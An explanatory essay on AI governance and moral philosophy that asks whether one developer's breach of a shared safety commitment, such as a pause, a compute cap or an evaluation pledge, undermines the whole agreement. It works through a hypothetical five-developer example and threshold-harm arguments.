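# When one party's breach of a shared AI safety commitment undermines the whole agreement

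## Shared safety commitments and what counts as a breach

A shared safety commitment is a promise by several companies or states to limit or check their development of artificial intelligence (AI), and that loses much of its value if only some of them keep it. They may promise to pause work on more powerful models, to stay under a ceiling on computing power, or to test models for dangerous abilities before release. In September 2026 the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Huamani and Chan (2026) noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of the leading companies could in theory slow down alone, but the industry's proposals depended on rivals acting together. The worry is commercial, and OpenAI has since asked for common standards so that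 companies that test for longer do not lose ground to faster ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

Nearly everyone accepts that a shared safety commitment fails if all the parties break it, but it does not follow that each party's breach matters. If every household in a town waters its lawn through a drought, the reservoir runs dry, but the effect of one household doing so is too small to measure. The cumulative effect is the combined result when many parties breach, and the marginal effect is the difference one breach makes, given what everyone else does. When the cumulative effect is disastrous, the marginal effect can be almost nothing or very large. The old argument that people must obey rules because society needs them does not establish which is true of an agreement among AI developers.

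A breach is conduct that violates a commitment still in force. Game theorists, who study choices that depend on other people's choices, call it defection. A breach can matter in two separate ways. One is direct harm, which is the damage or risk it causes even if no other party changes its conduct. Suppose a developer has promised to test each model for whether it can help with biological weapons, but secretly skips the test and releases a model that gives an attacker a step he lacked. The attack kills people, but nobody traces it to the model, so the other parties carry on as before.

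The destabilising effect of a breach is the further breaches or withdrawals it causes. Suppose a developer openly exceeds a training cap to build a better weather-forecasting model, and two rivals decide that the cap no longer holds and start large training runs on general-purpose models. The weather model endangers no one, so the direct harm is close to zero, and all the damage comes from the rivals' reactions. How bad such reactions get depends partly on the response window, the time after a breach begins during which the other parties can still act effectively.

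### Pauses, compute caps and evaluation commitments

Almost every commitment of this kind uses the terms "training compute" and "frontier model". Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Because capability is hard to write into law, California's SB 53 instead sets a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

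A pause is a commitment to stop developing models beyond a stated level for a time. Pauses differ in what they count as "developing". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the widest version, which it calls a "Halt". This is a global moratorium on both developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has justified confidence that it can continue without catastrophe. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, describes a narrower version in which the government makes companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, leaving none for training. This would not stop all progress, because companies could stockpile training data beforehand and human researchers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

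A still narrower pause postpones only pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. Anthropic chose to do this in November 2026, for at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a delay of that kind, with other research continuing, sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, a figure he suspects is slightly low. The estimate comes from a model that involves a lot of guesswork. But if it is even roughly right, a developer could comply with the wording of a narrow pause and give up almost nothing, and rivals who had agreed to "a pause" might find they had agreed to very different things.

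A breach of a pause is a training run started despite it, most likely in an existing data centre that everyone already knows about. From outside, the building looks much the same whether its chips are serving customers or training a successor model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts this among the field's hard problems. Anthropic's delay is a small example. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, as a sceptical blogger complained in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. He does believe that something moved, because Anthropic also mentioned the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That check is indirect and only works on companies that are selling shares. The AI Futures Project would rather put auditors inside the companies, with the access of privileged employees.

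A compute cap limits how much computing power a party uses to train a model or how much it holds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with both kinds of cap. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and allow those between 10^22 and 10^24 only with approval and monitoring. Anyone holding more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The 10^24 limit is one hundredth of California's threshold, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would have exceeded it. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

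AI would keep improving under a fixed cap on training compute, because better data and better algorithms let developers get more out of the same number of operations, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. A cap therefore differs from a pause, and a party could comply fully while still releasing a more dangerous model every year. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research. Compliance with those restrictions is far harder to check, because a few people can develop an idea without the thousands of chips that a training run needs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate methods for checking such limits, several of them meant to uncover secret projects.

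A cap sets a numerical limit, so a training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP under a limit of 10^24 is clearly a breach. Detecting the run is harder. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A hidden site could therefore be several hundred times larger than the one Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored and still escape satellite detection. Paper trails can help. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but at least hundreds of thousands of the rest have no known owner.

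To breach a commitment, a large company would probably be less likely to use a hidden warehouse than to misdescribe what it runs in a declared building or split one big run across several sites. Coarse records of chip use would sometimes be enough to raise suspicion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. Such suspicion is a reason to send inspectors, but the other parties would still have to decide what to do in the meantime.

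An evaluation commitment is a promise to test models for dangerous capabilities, and often to publish the results, before a stated step such as release. The best-known example is *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen companies accepted that May and others joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

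Some breaches of this commitment are much easier to see than others. If a company publishes no framework, the public can see that. If it skips a test and keeps quiet, only its own staff know. There is a large grey area between these cases, where a company rushes the test, runs it on a weaker version of the model, or sets a threshold so vague that no result could cross it. *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, notes that the company itself decides which risks count as intolerable. The company is therefore also the first judge of whether it has breached the commitment.

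Specific wording can make it clearer what counts as a breach. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026 (see Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*), left much open at first. On 3 December the signatories agreed that by the end of the month they would hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It is easy to check whether a company has met that commitment. The same announcement says the companies "aim to" convene a board committee by the end of January 2027, a commitment that seems hard to breach because it only requires them to try.

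The three kinds of commitment also depend on the other parties to different degrees. A company that tests its own model protects the public from that model whatever its rivals do, though testing may slow it down. A pause depends much more on what others do. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese halt without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years before the next country did. Compute caps are closer to pauses in this respect. One party's breach can therefore deprive the others of more of the benefit when a commitment relies more heavily on everyone's restraint.

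### Five developers and one limit

Five hypothetical developers, A, B, C, D and E, serve as a simple running example. They hold 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 percent of the group's computing power. They agree that none of them will train a model using more than a certain amount of compute. Even E has enough chips to exceed this limit. Nobody outside the group can build anything comparable for now.

Suppose C trains a model at twice the limit. There are at least four stories about how this came about.

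In one case, C breaches the agreement by training the model while still a party to it. The other four learn that C's promise did not stop it. If C hid the run and they found out by luck, they also learn that their monitoring missed it, and they have to wonder what else it missed and whether C is the only party in breach.

In another, C first announces that it is leaving. This is withdrawal, which means leaving a commitment openly, whether under its terms or against them. The others still lose C's restraint, but C tells them it is leaving, and they may have time to respond. Finke recommends a four-month notice period for a treaty on AI because the fastest builders have put up a frontier data centre in about four months, so the remaining parties could respond before they fell behind. Parties may still dispute whether an open withdrawal is valid. Finke notes that the United Nations does not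 recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, so a state may believe that it has withdrawn while others hold that it is still bound and in breach.

C might instead have revised its promise, rewriting it so that the conduct is no longer a breach. If all five companies had signed a single text, C would need the others' agreement to do this. But if the common limit consists of five parallel policies, each published by the company it binds, C can raise its own limit one day and start training the next. AI companies have rewritten their safety policies in much this way. The others cannot accuse C of breaking its word, but they have learned that C will keep a promise only while it is convenient, and they may well start to treat their own policies the same way. Revision may be no better for the agreement than an open breach, which at least leaves the rule in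 place for people to cite.

If C never joined the agreement, the other four learn something about its plans but not about its reliability, because C promised them nothing. They knew from the start that a fifth of the computing power was not covered by the limit, and presumably agreed to the limit with that in mind.

All four stories involve the same model and nearly the same direct harm, though a secret run might be somewhat riskier because C couldn't bring in outside testers without revealing it. The stories differ in what A, B, D and E now have reason to expect from C and from each other. Any destabilising effect has to come through those expectations, so a report that "a company exceeded the limit" leaves out most of what its rivals need to know.

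### Few parties instead of millions

Philosophers who asked whether one violation matters were mostly thinking about citizens and the law. When one person among millions cheats on his taxes, the loss is too small for the treasury to detect, and no other taxpayer changes his mind about paying because of him.

Frontier AI has far fewer parties. The AI Futures Project assumes three frontier companies when it calculates how much risk each may run, and the White House accord has six signatories, one of which mainly sells chips. In a group of five, A's conduct alone covers more than a third of what the agreement was supposed to restrain. The parties also know each other by name, so B can watch A and make its own restraint depend on A's, which a taxpayer can't do with a stranger. Five companies under a voluntary agreement may have only each other's reactions to enforce it, whereas a state keeps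 collecting taxes from everyone else when one citizen cheats. The harm also need not build up gradually, as it does with the reservoir, because one developer could cause a catastrophe if a single model is capable of it.

Even in a small group, a breach may not matter. If A has already exceeded the limit, a breach by B may change very little, because the dangerous model exists either way. A company can also argue that its rivals would have broken the agreement anyway, and sometimes it will be right. E's breach is harder to judge. With 5 percent of the computing power, E is more like the taxpayer than A is, so its breach might have no consequences, but it might also give A the reason it was looking for to stop holding back.

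## The argument that rules must be obeyed because society needs them

The taxpayer whose cheating nobody notices is an old problem for philosophers who ask whether people have a moral duty to obey the law. One traditional answer was that people have this duty because they consented to be governed. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, rejected this answer. Klosko's *The Moral Obligation to Obey the Law* quotes his reply that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language does not agree to his government by staying in the country, any more than a man carried aboard a ship asleep agrees to obey its master by not leaping into the ocean.

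Hume thought people should obey governments because governments are useful. He admitted that a man may sometimes gain more from fraud than he loses from the damage it does to society. But he thought people far more often give up large, distant interests for small, immediate ones, so they need magistrates to hold them to their real interests. Obedience, Hume wrote, is "a new duty which must be invented to support that of justice". The duty lasts only as long as it serves its purpose, and in *Political Essays* he allowed that it gives way when obeying would plainly ruin the public. Otherwise he demanded "exact obedience" to the magistrate, without which he thought political society could not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) quotes that phrase in order to attack it.

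Two later philosophers built on the idea of necessity. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1978 that if a task is necessary in human life, whoever has that task has a right to what it requires. If a ship needs a pilot, for example, the pilot has a right to the wheel. In his 1981 article "Must We Obey? Necessity as a Ground of Obligation", Tony Honoré argued that an uncle has a duty to see that his orphaned nephew is cared for, although he never agreed to it, because the child needs someone and the uncle is the suitable person. Honoré thought that the state similarly has to look after the people born in it, and that they have to comply with its laws in return.

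Honoré also argued that an immigrant knows the country would not let him stay unless he agreed to obey its laws, and that a native-born citizen, whom the state must look after, can hardly owe less. Greenawalt (1985) rejects this argument in *The Natural Duty to Obey the Law*. A country with too many doctors might reasonably admit a foreign doctor only if she agrees to work in a remote area, but that would not entitle it to send its own doctors there. Similarly, what one AI developer promises to join an agreement does not determine what a developer outside the agreement owes.

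### The argument step by step

None of these three philosophers wrote the argument in exactly the following form, but together they supply most of it:

1. People cannot live decently together unless someone makes and enforces common rules.
2. Whoever has that task has a right to whatever the task requires.
3. The task requires general obedience, meaning that most people follow the rules most of the time.
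4. Therefore the task requires each person's obedience on each occasion.
5. Therefore each person has a duty to obey on each occasion.

If the argument fails, it fails by inferring that each act of obedience is necessary because general obedience is. Suppose a committee of ten needs six members present to make a decision. If nine turn up, any one of them could have stayed at home and the committee could still have decided. If only six turn up, every one of them is necessary. The committee needs general attendance in both cases, so a member cannot infer from that need alone whether his own attendance is necessary.

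The argument for a shared safety commitment runs the same way. The world needs AI developers not to build certain models too soon, this requires general restraint, and so it requires C's restraint on this training run. With five developers, the last step may well be correct. If the limit achieves its purpose only while all five keep to it, general restraint has to include C's. But anyone making this argument has to show that the limit works like that, and calling restraint "necessary" doesn't show it.

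Adding Hume's word "exact" to the third premise would close the gap in the argument, because if society needs exact obedience, it needs every act of obedience. But the premise would then be a much stronger claim about how societies work, and that claim is probably false.

### Disobedience that legal systems survive

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* calls Hume's claim "empiricism without the facts". Citing the legal philosopher Leslie Green's 1988 work, the entry notes that legal systems tolerate some disobedience and still function. An earlier version spoke of "harmless disobedience". Dropping the word "harmless" improves the objection, because a legal system can also survive a lot of direct harm, as it does when people commit murder.

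That is enough to refute Hume on exact obedience. It doesn't show how much disobedience a legal system can survive, and it shows even less about agreements between AI companies. States can tolerate tax cheats partly because they catch and punish some of them. The encyclopedia reports an argument that a legal system that could not justifiably use force could not assure law-abiding people that others won't take advantage of them. A voluntary accord gives its signatories little such assurance. It might therefore collapse after fewer violations than a state would survive, so the resilience of states is poor evidence about whether an accord would last.

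Violations that nobody notices are harder still for the necessity argument. They are also a problem for anyone who believes in a general obligation to obey the law, which Raz and M.B.E. Smith both came to deny. Greenawalt uses such cases against the legal philosopher Philip Soper, who held that people should obey out of respect for officials trying in good faith to govern well. Disobedience is an affront to those officials only if they learn of it.

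Soper's defenders might point to the small chance that an official will find out. Greenawalt replies that if remote chances count, it is more straightforward to worry that the violator will form a bad habit or set a bad example. A developer that secretly skips a safety test sets no example for its rivals as long as the skip stays secret. It might still form a habit, since staff who got away with skipping one test may find the next one easier to skip. That danger is real, but it comes from one company's later conduct and does not show that the agreement needed this particular test.

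The necessity argument also covers less law than it seems to. Much of what a legitimate government does is optional, as the earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out. Governments zone residential areas, choose official languages and declare national holidays. Even necessary laws draw lines that could reasonably have gone elsewhere, such as the age of consent. A compute cap has the same problem. Perhaps the world needs some limit on training runs, but surely the limit doesn't need to be 10^24 operations rather than 1.1 × 10^24. A developer that lands between those two numbers has breached a rule without doing anything that would be wrong on safety grounds alone. There may be excellent reasons to hold everyone to the exact number, such as the difficulty of policing a vague one, but these are reasons for having clear rules and would apply just as well to a different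 number.

### Assault, taxes and customs

In Honoré's family cases, a particular child goes without care if the uncle does nothing. Most lawbreaking has no such effect on a particular person. Greenawalt accepts that family relationships like this can create duties nobody agreed to, and asks which laws resemble them. Laws that protect bodily security are one example. They aim to protect each person, so one assault defeats that aim for the victim, however peaceful everyone else has been. The state therefore needs everyone to comply with laws like these.

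A man who evades the draft or a customs duty might not interfere with the state's efforts at all. If he fails to pay $10,000 in tax, the national debt rises by $10,000, an effect so slight that it hardly makes sense to call his payment "necessary". The reply that the state also needs to share its burdens fairly, and that the tax cheat frustrates this need, would rest on fairness rather than necessity.

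Even the law against assault doesn't fully support Honoré's argument. An assault defeats the law's aim for one victim, but it doesn't stop the state from keeping order, so in that broader sense the attacker's compliance wasn't necessary either. Greenawalt adds that appealing to the state's need seems superfluous here, because one could speak more directly of a duty not to violate what other people are entitled to expect. The distinction therefore identifies violations that are bad in themselves but leaves open whether they do any wider damage.

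An evaluation commitment often resembles the law against assault. If an untested model helps an attacker, the tests that four other developers ran don't protect his victims. A pause meant to gain time is more like a tax. If developer C trains for two weeks longer than it should and then stops, the others lose some of the time they were trying to gain but keep most of it.

A compute cap can resemble either, depending on what the parties want from it. If they believe that one model above the limit could cause a catastrophe, then one breach can defeat the cap's entire aim, leaving no one whom it still protects. If they want to slow progress overall, C's run at twice the limit removes part of the benefit. The five developers may have signed the same limit for different reasons, in which case they could agree on every fact about C's model and still disagree about whether C's breach undermined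 the whole agreement.

### What if everyone did that?

Klosko gives an example similar to the household that waters its lawn in a drought. Brown doesn't fix her car's broken catalytic converter, the part that cleans the exhaust. The air stays acceptable as long as most other drivers obey the pollution laws, and Brown has more money to spend on her family. If we only add up the consequences, society is slightly better off because she broke the law.

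Utilitarians judge conduct by how much good it does. Some try to avoid this result by judging rules instead of individual acts. They argue that a general rule of obeying pollution laws has better consequences than a general rule of ignoring them, so Brown should fix the car. The philosopher J.J.C. Smart called this "superstitious rule worship", since it makes no sense for someone who cares about good consequences to insist on a rule when breaking it does more good. Klosko also reports the widely held view that judging rules and judging acts lead utilitarians to recommend the same acts. If the best rule is the one that benefits society most, it seems that the rule should include an exception for violations like Brown's.

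Marcus Singer's generalisation principle of 1961 holds that an act is wrong if the consequences would be undesirable were everyone to act that way in the same circumstances. It is therefore irrelevant that Brown's own act would be harmless. The principle is a moral version of the question parents ask, "What if everyone did that?" It would fill the gap in the necessity argument, because nobody would have to show that each act of obedience is necessary. Each act of disobedience would be wrong because general disobedience would have undesirable consequences.

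Greenawalt tests Singer's principle with the example of Peter. The law prohibits polluting rivers, and Peter knows that the water would be harmed if everyone who found it convenient discharged a certain substance into it. He also knows that most people will obey, that his own discharge and those of the few other violators won't affect the water, and that he can keep what he did secret. The principle still condemns the discharge.

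Peter can reply that moral rules should apply to everyone alike, and that his does. Under his rule, anyone who knows that other people's compliance will make their own discharge harmless may go ahead. Greenawalt rejects the objection that everyone could then reason this way and ruin the river, because Peter has taken account of what other people are actually going to do. If more of them began to discharge, or were about to, the discharges might become harmful, and his own rule would then require him to stop. Insisting that he shouldn't rely on other people's failure to reason as he does just repeats the generalisation principle, which is what needed defending.

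Greenawalt's better defence is that people like Peter are bad judges of their own cases. They are unsure how others will behave and when the harm will start, and they tend to underestimate the damage their own acts do. If everyone may break a rule whenever they think doing so is harmless, too many people will think so. The worry applies even to honest companies, since a developer that wants to finish a training run has an incentive to conclude that the run is safe.

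The principle also needs limits. Society would starve if everyone became a dentist, but it would also be bad if nobody did, so asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help someone choose a career. The question also gives no reason to condemn celibacy, because enough other people want children. Greenawalt's most useful exception is that a person no longer has a duty to walk around a lawn if everyone else has already destroyed the grass by walking on it, because one more crossing does no added harm.

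AI companies could invoke that exception often. If A, B and D have all exceeded the limit, E can compare the agreement to a lawn whose grass is already gone. But the exception applies only if the harm has already happened and E's conduct adds nothing to it. A company is more likely to say that its rivals are about to exceed the limit, which doesn't meet the first condition. Even a few actual breaches may not meet it, just as a few footprints don't destroy a lawn. And a second dangerous model may add to the danger from the first, in which case the exception doesn't apply even after a rival's breach.

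Greenawalt's other character, Diana, is a sober driver wondering whether to exceed a 30-mile-per-hour limit at four in the morning. She believes that any other sober driver could safely do the same at that hour. Unlike Peter's discharge, which is harmless only because other people hold back, Diana's speeding would be harmless even if everyone in her situation sped, so "What if everyone did that?" is a weak objection to it.

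One could still argue that Diana should obey because people do better with a rule that allows no exceptions. Greenawalt thinks whether they do depends on how many harmless cases there are, how reliably people can recognise them, and how much damage their mistakes do. Parents, for example, tell small children never to do something but let older children do it under certain conditions. He concludes that there is no general duty of even moderate strength to obey every law on every occasion. People do have a duty to obey laws that serve the state's proper ends when their own compliance and that of their fellows may reasonably be thought necessary to achieve those ends, but this duty does not cover applications of the law where general disobedience plainly would do no harm.

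A developer that exceeds a training cap to build a weather model would like its case to be treated like Diana's. If the model can only forecast weather, every developer could build one safely. But the others can't easily check that, and a mistake could do far more harm than a speeding accident. Under Greenawalt's own test, these are reasons for a strict cap, perhaps with a procedure for approving exceptions in advance so that the developer doesn't decide for itself whether its model is harmless.

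### Fairness to those who comply

Peter's discharge does no harm, but many people feel that he has cheated someone. H.L.A. Hart in 1955 and John Rawls in 1964 explained why. People who benefit from a fair scheme of cooperation owe it to those who obey its rules to do their part and not take a free ride. Peter enjoys a clean river because his neighbours pay to dispose of their waste properly, and he saves the money by not doing the same. Diana gets home early, but she takes nothing from anyone, because her speeding was safe without other drivers' restraint.

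The usual objection is that people can't incur debts for benefits they never accepted. A state provides security to everyone in its territory, whether they want it or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with life insurance. Refusing a policy may be irrational, but that doesn't entitle anyone to provide one anyway and charge the person who refused. Klosko has answered that some goods, such as security, are so basic that we can presume everyone would want them. The encyclopedia replies that a person who sincerely, even foolishly, rejects such a benefit isn't trying to exploit anybody.

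Parties to an AI agreement are in a weaker position to object than citizens are, because they signed it. A developer that accepted the limit, then secretly exceeded it while benefiting from its rivals' restraint, fits Hart's and Rawls's description almost exactly. A developer that never joined can say that it never asked others to restrain themselves, though it may benefit greatly from their restraint.

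Fairness also depends on the terms of the scheme. According to the encyclopedia, the argument is much weaker where a state distributes its benefits unjustly. E, the smallest of the five, might complain that the limit mostly protects A's lead. That would not entitle E to cheat in secret, since E could have refused to sign or asked for better terms. But if A pressured E into signing, or later changed how the limit works to suit itself, A's appeal to fair play would seem hypocritical.

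### Wrong without being destabilising

Even if Singer, Hart and Rawls are all correct and Peter acted wrongly, the river is still clean. Nobody knows what he did, so no other factory owner copies him and none of his neighbours feels like a fool for obeying. Greenawalt designed the case to isolate the wrong from any harm, so it can't serve as evidence that such wrongs lead to more violations.

In this literature, the legal philosopher John Finnis comes closest to describing a destabilising effect, in an argument about promises. If people freely broke promises whenever the other party had died or would never find out, everyone would come to know this, and nobody could rely on a promise that had to be kept in such circumstances. That would be a serious loss, although Greenawalt doubts how large it would be, since people might make more of their promises in front of witnesses. But the loss is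 the cumulative effect of a general practice of breaking promises, which one secret breach doesn't create.

An act can also destabilise an agreement without being wrong. If C withdraws with proper notice, it breaks no promise and doesn't free-ride. B and D may still decide that the limit no longer holds and start their own large runs the same week. C's blameless exit would then do more damage to the agreement than a breach that nobody discovered.

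Disobedience might even strengthen a system. Greenawalt imagines a society so law-abiding that people who peacefully break a law and accept their punishment make others more alert to questions of justice. He offers this only as a possibility, but the claim that every violation weakens the rules also needs to be checked against evidence.

Unfairness may well affect what happens next, because people resent it. If D discovers that C was training in secret while D held back, D may leave the agreement in anger, stay and demand inspectors, or do nothing because C's model turned out to be no good. C owed D the same thing in each case, so we can't use that obligation to predict how D will respond.

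## How much harm one breach does by itself

Suppose A, B, D and E don't react to C's training run. The direct harm of C's breach is then how much worse things turn out than if C hadn't trained its model. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) begins with a case where the harm is easy to work out. A factory owner dumps poison in a stream, and a girl downstream drinks the water and dies. She would have lived if he had disposed of the poison safely.

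The calculation is harder when several parties cause a harm together. If five breaches lead to 1,000 deaths, they may not have caused 200 each. Kagan shows why with a kind of example taken from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. If five people save 25 lives in a rescue that four could have managed, the fifth saves nobody by staying. Yet crediting each rescuer with five lives implies that the fifth should stay even if he could leave and save someone else who will otherwise die. Kagan concludes that a person's share of a joint result needn't have any connection with the difference he makes.

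The harm one breach does therefore depends on how the harms from separate breaches combine, and nobody has measured that for AI. All the figures for the five developers are illustrative and were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### Harm that starts at a threshold

Kagan describes a village that lives off the fish in a small lake. If each villager sticks to a fixed catch, the fish replace themselves, and taking one extra fish doesn't change that. But if several dozen villagers each take one extra, the fish population crashes and the whole village suffers. The harm starts at a threshold, and nobody knows exactly where it is.

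Harm of this kind doesn't grow in proportion to the number of violations. The economist Roy Harrod pointed out in 1936 that a million lies, told close enough together, may destroy much more than a million times as much trust as one lie does. The philosopher David Lyons argued in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) that the question "What would happen if everyone did the same?" has the same answer as "What would happen if I did this?", provided that "the same" includes everything relevant about the situation. Peter reasoned similarly when he treated other people's compliance as part of his own situation. Critics have since constructed examples in which the two questions have different answers, partly because of disputes about how to count harms that start at a threshold. But for direct harm, Lyons was surely right that the description of an act should include what the other parties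 are doing.

Suppose that harm begins once more than 10 percent of the five developers' combined computing power runs outside the cap, and that a developer in breach runs all its chips that way. If E alone breaches, the total is 5 percent and there is no harm, but a breach by D alone brings the total to 15 percent and harm begins, as it would if A, B or C breached alone. Under these assumptions, E's breach never affects whether harm begins, because E's 5 percent is too little by itself and a breach by any other developer puts the total at 15 percent or more without E.

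A small developer can still cause harm by adding to another developer's breach. If harm began only above 35 percent, A could breach alone without causing any, but E would then trigger it by raising the total to 40 percent. This can also happen when a developer moves only some of its chips. Under the original 10 percent threshold, B could run 8 percent of the group's computing power outside the cap without causing harm if everyone else complied, but adding E's 5 percent would bring the total to 13 percent.

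The harm that A and E trigger together would not have happened without both breaches. But when A and B both breach under the 10 percent threshold, either company's chips are enough to cause the harm, so it would have happened even if one of them had complied. A company that defends its breach by pointing to a rival's may therefore be right that its own breach made no difference, and the rival may be right in saying the same, even though the harm is real.

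### Effects too small to notice

Some acts seem to contribute to a harm without any threshold. Parfit imagined 10,000 wounded, intensely thirsty people in a desert, and 10,000 other people who each have a pint of water. Those with water can pour their pints into a cart that will carry it into the desert, to be shared equally among the wounded. One pint gives each wounded person perhaps an extra drop, as Fanciullo explains in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, and nobody can feel the effect of a drop. But if everyone contributes, each wounded person gets a full pint.

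In 1984 Parfit held that a harm or benefit can be real even if the person affected doesn't notice it, and that we sometimes have to judge an act by the effects of what people do together. He later gave up the second claim. "I now believe that the mistake was mine," Parfit (1988) wrote in *What We Together Do*, a rough draft in which he argues that we never need to appeal to those joint effects. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raises the question of imperceptible harm about two real events, the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal toxic leak, which killed some people and allegedly had slight, painless effects on many more.

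Kagan accepts that some harms can be imperceptible but doubts that pain can be. He adapts a case of Parfit's in which a victim is wired to a machine with 1,000 switches. The victim feels nothing when all the switches are off and is in agony when all are on, but supposedly he can never feel the difference that one more switch makes. Kagan argues that this is impossible. If we ask the victim after each switch whether he is in pain, he says "no" at the start and "yes" at the end, so his answer must change at some switch. At least one switch therefore makes a perceptible difference, which means the machine has a threshold. The philosopher Julia Nefsky isn't convinced by arguments of this sort.

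AI developers mostly don't need to resolve that dispute, because the worst harm they might do is a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't, and a breach changes its probability. If C's training run raised the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, nobody would feel anything. But if the catastrophe would kill ten million people, the increase amounts to 10,000 expected deaths.

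### The chance of making the difference

Kagan uses the same kind of calculation for thresholds. A butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, placing a new order whenever he has sold that many. A shopper who buys one chicken will probably have no effect on his orders, but she has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. The expected result of her purchase is therefore that farmers raise and kill one more chicken.

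The expected harm of a breach is the chance that it crosses the threshold, multiplied by the harm of crossing it. If 1,000 parties breach and each is equally likely to be the decisive one, each breach has an expected harm of one thousandth of the total. If crossing the threshold would kill 50,000 people, each breach causes 50 expected deaths, even though 999 of the 1,000 parties made no difference. Kagan concludes that, in general, if the harm from everyone's acts outweighs the benefits, the expected harm of each act also outweighs its benefits, because both totals are divided by the same number.

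He then corrects a simplification in the story. If the butcher sells 67 chickens in a day, he orders two crates, just as he would if he had sold 66. So none of the 67 shoppers made a difference, including the one who bought the fiftieth chicken. Shoppers make a difference only when the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, and then every one of them does. A shopper who has no idea how many others will come still has a 1 in 25 chance of being part of such a total, so her expected effect is the same as before.

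The argument works only if the buyer doesn't know how many other people will buy a chicken. Kagan imagines that the "New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption" call her and prove that exactly 66 others will buy one that day. She then knows that her purchase won't change the order, and Kagan concedes that the purchase has zero expected harm, apart from any encouragement it gives to others.

Companies in a small agreement may sometimes be in the shopper's position. C knows who its four rivals are and roughly how many chips they own, and with good monitoring it would know whether they were complying. But the shopper can predict her effect because she knows the size of a crate and the number of customers, while no one can tell C whether a catastrophe becomes possible at twice the limit or at 20 times. As long as C is unsure about that, it can't treat the expected harm of its run as zero.

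### Buffers

People who are unsure where a threshold lies may still know that some locations are more likely than others. Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people usually know enough to reject the equal chances in Kagan's calculation. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next month.

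On Kagan's reasoning, each sale should have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing Richard to print 5,000 more shirts, so buying one shirt should lead to one extra shirt on average. Budolfson says the average is essentially zero. One purchase would matter only if exactly 18,000 other shirts sold that month, and Richard's sales have never come close to that number. The chance of triggering a print run is therefore far below 1 in 5,000, and the run would still be 5,000 shirts, which is too few to make up for the lower chance.

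Budolfson thinks real supply chains work similarly. Meat expires in lockers and on supermarket shelves, and ranchers decide how many cattle to raise mainly based on their land and finances. The buffers needn't be as large as Richard's, as long as we can rely on them being there. Similarly, one vote is very unlikely to decide an election if we know that one candidate has a solid lead. The distance between the present situation and the nearest tipping point matters most.

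This distance also matters in a group of five. Suppose the developers are all the same size and each of the other four has the same independent chance of breaching. C's breach is decisive only if the number of others who breach is exactly one short of what it takes to undermine the agreement.

| Breaches needed to cause the harm | Chance that C is decisive if each rival has a 10% chance of breaching | Chance that C is decisive if each rival has a 50% chance of breaching |
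|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.6% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 6.3% |

Dividing the harm by five would give C a 20 percent chance in every row. If the rivals are reliable and it takes three breaches to do any harm, that is about four times too high, as Budolfson would expect. But if one breach is enough, it is less than a third of the true figure. His objection is therefore a reason to find out where the threshold is. A developer that does may learn that its breach is more dangerous than an equal share would suggest.

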